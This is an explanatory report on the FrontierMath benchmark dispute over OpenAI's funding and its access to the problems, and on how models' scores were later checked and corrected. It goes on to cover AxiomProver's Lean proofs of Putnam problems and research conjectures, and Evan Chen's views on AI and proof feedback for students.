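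Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It would have the solutions to 250 and only the statements of the other 50, which formed a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The secrecy clause therefore explains why contributors were not told OpenAI's name, but it does not explain why many of them were told nothing about the sponsor.

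The holdout set was not yet finished. Besiroglu's reply had described it in the present tense, but at about the same time Glazer wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing it and had not independently verified the 25% score. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate.

Chen's post predates the disclosure and doesn't mention OpenAI. Chen isn't known to have commented publicly on the dispute, and it's unclear whether Chen knew about the funding. Carina Hong publicly criticised OpenAI's access and later founded Axiom Math, which Chen joined, but her criticism isn't evidence of Chen's opinion.

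### What the independent tests found

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap between this and OpenAI's score. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it tested on 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Glazer noted that the o3 announcement had contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The gap is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI invented its result, but it does show that the headline figure was for a set-up that the public could not use. o3-mini also scored lower in Epoch AI's test (11%) than in OpenAI's (32%).

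Later models allowed a more direct check for cheating. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from early 2026. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and the model solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and the model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 OpenAI did not have. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern on Tier 4, solving 5 of the 28 and 10 of the other 20.

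These results make it unlikely that memorised solutions explain those two models' scores. They don't rule out the subtler advantage the commenters described, because choosing experimental models by their FrontierMath scores might improve performance on the held-out problems too. They also don't settle what happened with o3 in 2024.

Stronger evidence came in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's access was exclusive, so its competitor Anthropic reached these scores without it.

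### From 2% to 98%

Progress was fairly gradual until the spring of 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 on a single attempt and 46% in at least one of 32 attempts. Each doubling of attempts helped less than the one before. Together, all the models tested by then had solved 57% of these problems. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record from 19% to 31% in January 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro later raised it to 38%.

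In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems now in the tier.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | not given | 97.6% | OpenAI |

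The two versions are not directly comparable, because many of the original problems were wrong. At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review of a sample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released the second version on 12 June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

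Errors of this kind can hold scores down, since a model that correctly solves a faulty problem may not match the answer key. On one public sample problem, several models had correctly answered the question as Epoch AI had mistakenly worded it. The apparent ceiling of late 2025 was thus probably due in part to flaws in the benchmark. Chen had praised the organisers for excluding guessable answers, not for getting every answer right, which turned out to be harder than they had thought. The sample problem about Artin's conjecture, a famous question on prime numbers, contained a nonsensical formula for four months before anyone reported it. The problem's author said that models had apparently guessed the intended formula.

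Only one private problem is left on Tier 4, so the benchmark is no longer much use for ranking the best models. A high score still means that a model can find the answers to hard problems across many areas of mathematics, often without the expert help Tao thought necessary. But each problem's author already knew the answer, and the literature may contain relevant work. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work.

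Epoch AI has since turned to problems that nobody had solved. For the first such collection, Open Problems, mathematicians wrote programs that can check whether a solution is correct without having a known solution to compare it with. Epoch AI also changed the business arrangement. According to its *FrontierMath* page for the collection, Epoch AI alone owns the problems, and any company can buy access to the checking programs, though so far only OpenAI has.

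A second collection requires proofs instead of numerical answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, working alone on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four systems scored zero. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*. The 3% score reflected what a model could do within the $300 budget, and AI could already prove much more outside that limit.

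## AxiomProver, research mathematics and teaching

AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, which Epoch AI's newest benchmark requires. Chen now works for Axiom Math, which owns the system and benefits when it does well. Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*.

### From an ordinary statement to a Lean proof

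Chen's papers with Axiom describe AxiomProver's inputs and outputs. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, tested the system on a conjecture about sets such as the totals that coins worth 3 and 5 can make. That set lacks only 1, 2, 4 and 7, and Fel's formula relates the missing numbers in any such set to some of its algebraic properties. The team gave AxiomProver the conjecture and its definitions in ordinary mathematical language, a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean, and the version of Lean to use. AxiomProver returned one file with the conjecture written in Lean and another with a complete proof. The team chose this conjecture partly because it expected Lean's mathematics library to contain what the proof would need.

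A program can check the second file, but a person still has to read the first. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows why with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because the checker would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that left the statement true but easier to prove would be worse, because the checker could accept a proof of it.

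Checking the statement can be a large job. Axiom later announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false, but the evidence is indirect.

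### The 2025 Putnam

The Putnam is a yearly North American contest for undergraduates with twelve proof problems. In December 2025 an official proctor gave Axiom each half of the paper after that session had begun, and AxiomProver solved all twelve problems, eight of them within the exam time. Axiom's commentary *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything*, published under the company's name on 8 January 2026, compares AxiomProver's proofs with those of the company's mathematicians. It lists Chen as one of five people on the mathematics team, so he was working with Axiom a month before he joked about the system's name. The commentary does not attribute passages or opinions to individuals, so its opinions are the company's and not necessarily Chen's.

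Problem A5 is to find which sequences of n − 1 plus and minus signs allow the most orderings of the numbers 1 to n, where an ordering must rise at each plus and fall at each minus. For n = 3, the signs + − allow two orderings, 1 3 2 and 2 3 1, while + + allows only 1 2 3. The sequences with alternating signs allow the most orderings.

Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver both cut each ordering at its largest or smallest number. The two pieces don't affect each other, so the count for a long sequence comes from the counts for shorter ones. Away from the ends, the largest number must be a peak and the smallest a valley, so either can appear only where the sign changes. Alternating signs therefore allow a cut at every position, and the signs in each piece alternate too, so the result follows by induction.

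This takes a couple of paragraphs on paper. The Lean proof has 2,054 lines, more than any of the other eleven, because it has to spell out every boundary case and every renumbering of the pieces. Axiom concedes that the file could be shorter.

Problem A6, by contrast, defeated "basically everyone in-house", but AxiomProver solved it. The problem defines a sequence by b₀ = 0 and bₙ₊₁ = 2bₙ² + bₙ + 1, which begins 0, 1, 4, 37, 2776. Contestants have to show that the term with index 2ᵏ⁺¹, minus twice the term with index 2ᵏ, is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺² but by no higher power of 2. For k = 1, the difference is 2776 − 2 × 4 = 2768, which is 16 × 173. One mathematician recognised that the problem belonged to the theory of p-adic numbers, which also lay behind the FrontierMath sample problem, and had the right idea but could not finish. AxiomProver's proof uses a clumsy treatment of power series that Axiom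 says no human would write.

Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's collection of the proofs, records what each one took. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes.)

| Problem | Solved during the exam | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | no | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 |
| A6 | no | 259 | 16 million | 588 |
| B3 | yes | 43 | 2.9 million | 340 |
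| B4 | no | 112 | 0.25 million | 1,061 |

A6 was not easy for AxiomProver either. It used more tokens on A6 than on A5 and solved it after the exam, even though the finished proof is less than a third as long. The length of a Lean proof seems to reflect how much bookkeeping an argument needs, not how hard the argument is to find. For example, one of Axiom's mathematicians solved B4, an inequality about a grid of numbers, with a single picture. AxiomProver worked through cases for 1,061 lines, yet B4 took by far the fewest tokens of the twelve problems.

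Axiom counts B1 and B5 as solved during the exam but lists 270 and 354 minutes for them, even though a Putnam session lasts only 180 minutes. Axiom doesn't explain its recorded times, which may add up the work of several agents running at once.

The team also underestimated its own system. It had not expected AxiomProver to solve A3, a two-player game, because combinatorics had been a weak area for AI, or B1, a geometry problem, because the system had no geometry engine. A3 turned out to have a simple winning strategy, with little to keep track of in Lean. AxiomProver proved B1 without a diagram, though the mathematicians had to draw one to follow the proof.

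Zhao (2026) shared the results with other Lean users in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, and Joseph Myers then welcomed the comparison of human and machine solutions. He would have preferred several AI systems to attempt each problem many times, so that people could count how often each approach appears. Axiom published one proof per problem and compared it with the efforts of a small group at a Putnam-solving party. A5 and A6 are good examples of how human and machine difficulty can differ, but they can't show how often this happens.

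### A conjecture about odd and even

Unlike the Putnam problems, the questions in Chen's papers with Axiom had no known answer. *Parity of k-Differentials in Genus Zero and One* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) settles one that came from geometry. A k-differential gives a surface a geometry that is flat except at certain points, where it looks like the tip of a cone. Mathematicians want to know when one such surface can be deformed into another, and a label called spin parity, either odd or even, can sometimes show that it can't. Evan Chen's coauthor Dawei Chen, a mathematician at Boston College, had worked out the label for the sphere and the torus with Quentin Gendron, but only by assuming a statement about whole numbers that they could not prove.

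Let k be an odd number, at least 3, and let m = (k − 1)/2. For a whole number n, let N(n) be the number of pairs (b₁, b₂) of whole numbers from 1 to m whose sum is greater than m and for which b₂ and n × b₁ leave the same remainder when divided by k. The conjecture was that for every n where neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor greater than 1 with k, N(n) is even if k is one more or one less than a multiple of 8, and odd otherwise. For k = 7, the values n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give counts of 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2.

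Dawei Chen mentioned the conjecture to Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician and Evan Chen's former mentor, at a conference in 2026. The team gave AxiomProver the bare statement, with no geometry, references or hints about method. The system found a connection with Jacobi symbols, a standard tool of number theory that assigns +1 or −1 to a pair of numbers. It also found a way to write the count as a difference:

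N(n) = F(n + 1) − F(n)

Here F(a) is the sum of ⌊(ai + m)/k⌋ over i from 1 to m. For k = 7 and n = 1, F(2) = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and F(1) = 0, which gives the correct count of 2.

The rest of the proof is about whether F(a) is odd or even. F(a) is the sum of two smaller counts. When a is odd, two nineteenth-century results show that both counts are even if the Jacobi symbol is +1 and both are odd if it is −1, so F(a) is even either way. When a is even, replacing a with a + k makes it odd, so the same results apply, but the replacement adds 1 + 2 + … + m to one of the counts. F(a) is therefore odd exactly when that sum is odd, and the sum depends only on k. Since exactly one of n and n + 1 is even, the difference F(n + 1) − F(n) is odd or even as the conjecture predicts.

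AxiomProver formalized only the formula for N(n) in Lean. The formula by itself doesn't determine whether N(n) is odd or even, so the proof of the conjecture also depends on an argument that people have to check. Chen and colleagues left out the classical results because proving them in Lean would have meant building up the library, and they wanted to test whether the system could discover something new. They state in the abstract that the geometric theorems were not formalized. Partial formalization is not unusual. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 have code that doesn't state the main theorem.

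The human authors chose the problem, decided which part to formalize and wrote the paper without AI. They explain the Lean statement line by line so that readers can compare it with the original. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The Lean statement avoids this trap by treating both sides as integers. The paper does not specify which author did what, so Evan Chen's part is unknown.

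### Six conjectures out of ten

In *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, Chen, Ono and Zhang (2026) gave AxiomProver all ten conjectures from another team's paper and reported what happened to each. This gives a better idea of how often the system fails than a single success on a chosen problem. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum, such as 4 = 3 + 1. The other team turned each partition into a polynomial, in this case (1 + x³)(1 + x), added up the reciprocals of these polynomials for all partitions of the same number, and made conjectures about the resulting fraction.

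AxiomProver stated and proved six of the ten in Lean. One is that the fraction is in lowest terms once the factors common to every part of its numerator are cancelled. In the version written for people, the proof starts from the complex numbers where the denominator is zero. If the numerator were also zero at one of them, the fraction would simplify further. But the parts of the numerator that aren't zero there all point in the same direction in the complex plane, so they can't add up to zero.

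The system also found a counterexample to part of a seventh conjecture. In the list of coefficients 4, 10, 18, 18, 20, 18, 18, 10, 4, the square of each number should be at least the product of its two neighbours, but 18 × 18 = 324 is less than 18 × 20 = 360. The other team replied that it had meant to exclude small cases such as this one. The corrected conjecture is still open, as are the remaining three, which concern whether a polynomial can be factored and how its coefficients rise and fall.

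Six out of ten slightly overstates the result, since two of the six conjectures are equivalent. Few people can have tried the problems before, because the other team posted them on 11 May 2026, only eight days before the date on the solutions. Success is much rarer on problems that have been open for longer. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that another system working in Lean solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

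The partition paper still needed a good deal of work after the proofs were complete. The Lean files did not resemble the argument in the paper, so writing it meant reconstructing the ideas before explaining them. The checker had confirmed that the theorems were true, but its output did not show why.

### Closed problems and open-ended research

Axiom ends its Putnam commentary by contrasting olympiads with research. It calls olympiad problems "closed" because the solver is given a statement to prove. Researchers also introduce definitions, build theories and choose how to look at a problem. Axiom wrote in January 2026 that AI was "not there yet".

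Chen had written about this contrast ten years earlier, but about students rather than AI. Chen (2016), in *Against the “Research vs. Olympiads” Mantra*, agreed that olympiads are very different from research but objected that people bring this up only to belittle olympiad medallists: "It's true. And I wish people would stop saying it." In a 2026 post, Chen named slow feedback on open problems as one of the things that had been unappealing about research, though this remark wasn't about AI either.

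The tasks in Chen's papers were also closed in Axiom's sense, since other people had already chosen the definitions and written down the conjectures. The same is true of many of the results that made AI famous among mathematicians in 2026. In May, OpenAI's model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

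OpenAI's result weakens the contrast, because it shows that a closed question can still require a new way of looking at the problem, which Axiom had counted as part of research. The 1946 conjecture had a short statement, but the counterexample used ideas from a distant field, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Proof length has also become less of a barrier. In July 2026, Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a delicate proof of 150 pages. By September, Anthropic had a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that people had expected this to take years. The proof's 13 million lines of Lean follow mathematics that people had already worked out, so they are better evidence that AI can sustain a long proof than that it can invent new mathematics.

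There is less evidence that AI can decide which questions or definitions are worth having. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes one suggestive case. Five mathematicians asked Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to search for certain large values connected with card shuffling. The program it wrote produced higher-dimensional cubes, a structure that nobody had asked for or noticed in 50 years. But it was the mathematicians who recognised the cubes, by studying the program.

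### Feedback on students' proofs

Chen's clearest recent opinion of AI is about teaching, and it is much less favourable than Axiom's account of its prover. It appears in a footnote to *After AMM 2026* (Chen, 2026), a post about the American Masters in Mathematics, a new contest that about 200 students took part in in May 2026. Chen is head writer for OMEGA, the organisation behind the contest.

At the event, Richard Rusczyk, who founded the maths education company Art of Problem Solving, asked what was missing from American maths education. Chen recalls mumbling something about proofs and later wishing the answer had been "what do we even have?" Chen thinks proofs make mathematics far more interesting than problems that ask only for a number, but typical high school students have almost nowhere to get regular feedback on their proofs. The few contests that offer it do so only a few times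 a year in total. When students or parents ask where else to go, Chen has no good answer and sends them a handout. Feedback is probably scarce because marking students' proofs takes as much skilled labour as marking proofs at the IMO.

Chen wondered in the footnote whether AI might eventually help, but added that in the cases tried so far, "it's not reliable enough yet". In the post, he doesn't name the models, give the number of proofs or describe the mistakes. His assessment is an experienced grader's impression from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

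The remark is compatible with AxiomProver's success. A student needs to know where an argument fails and whether the idea behind it can be saved. A system that translated the student's proof into Lean might repair a gap along the way, and the student would never learn about it. If the system translated the gap faithfully, Lean would reject the proof, but somebody would still have to explain the error in terms the student understood.

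The contest itself tried a human solution by holding review sessions where students could talk to graders after the exam. Chen reports that nobody knew how these would go, and that some reviewers didn't know which problem they had to discuss. The sessions worked anyway, and students often wanted someone to explain the problems they hadn't finished, or to chat about mathematics and life.

This fits Chen's long-standing view of what contests are for. In *Brianchon is fair game*, a March 2024 post, Chen argued that olympiads should develop talent and not merely identify it, and that problems should therefore reward good preparation, though without keeping to a fixed syllabus. In *Lessons from math olympiads*, Chen counts the friendships that gifted students make among the main benefits. These posts are about students and do not mention AI.

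Chen does not appear to have published any rules on students' use of AI for the American Masters, for OTIS or for USEMO, a proof contest Chen also runs. Chen took part in podcasts and fireside chats at the May event, but no comments on AI from those sessions seem to be public. Chen does use AI for programming. In November 2025, while using Anthropic's coding agent on the software that handles OTIS applications, Chen reported hitting the usage limit and feeling "like a lazy bum".
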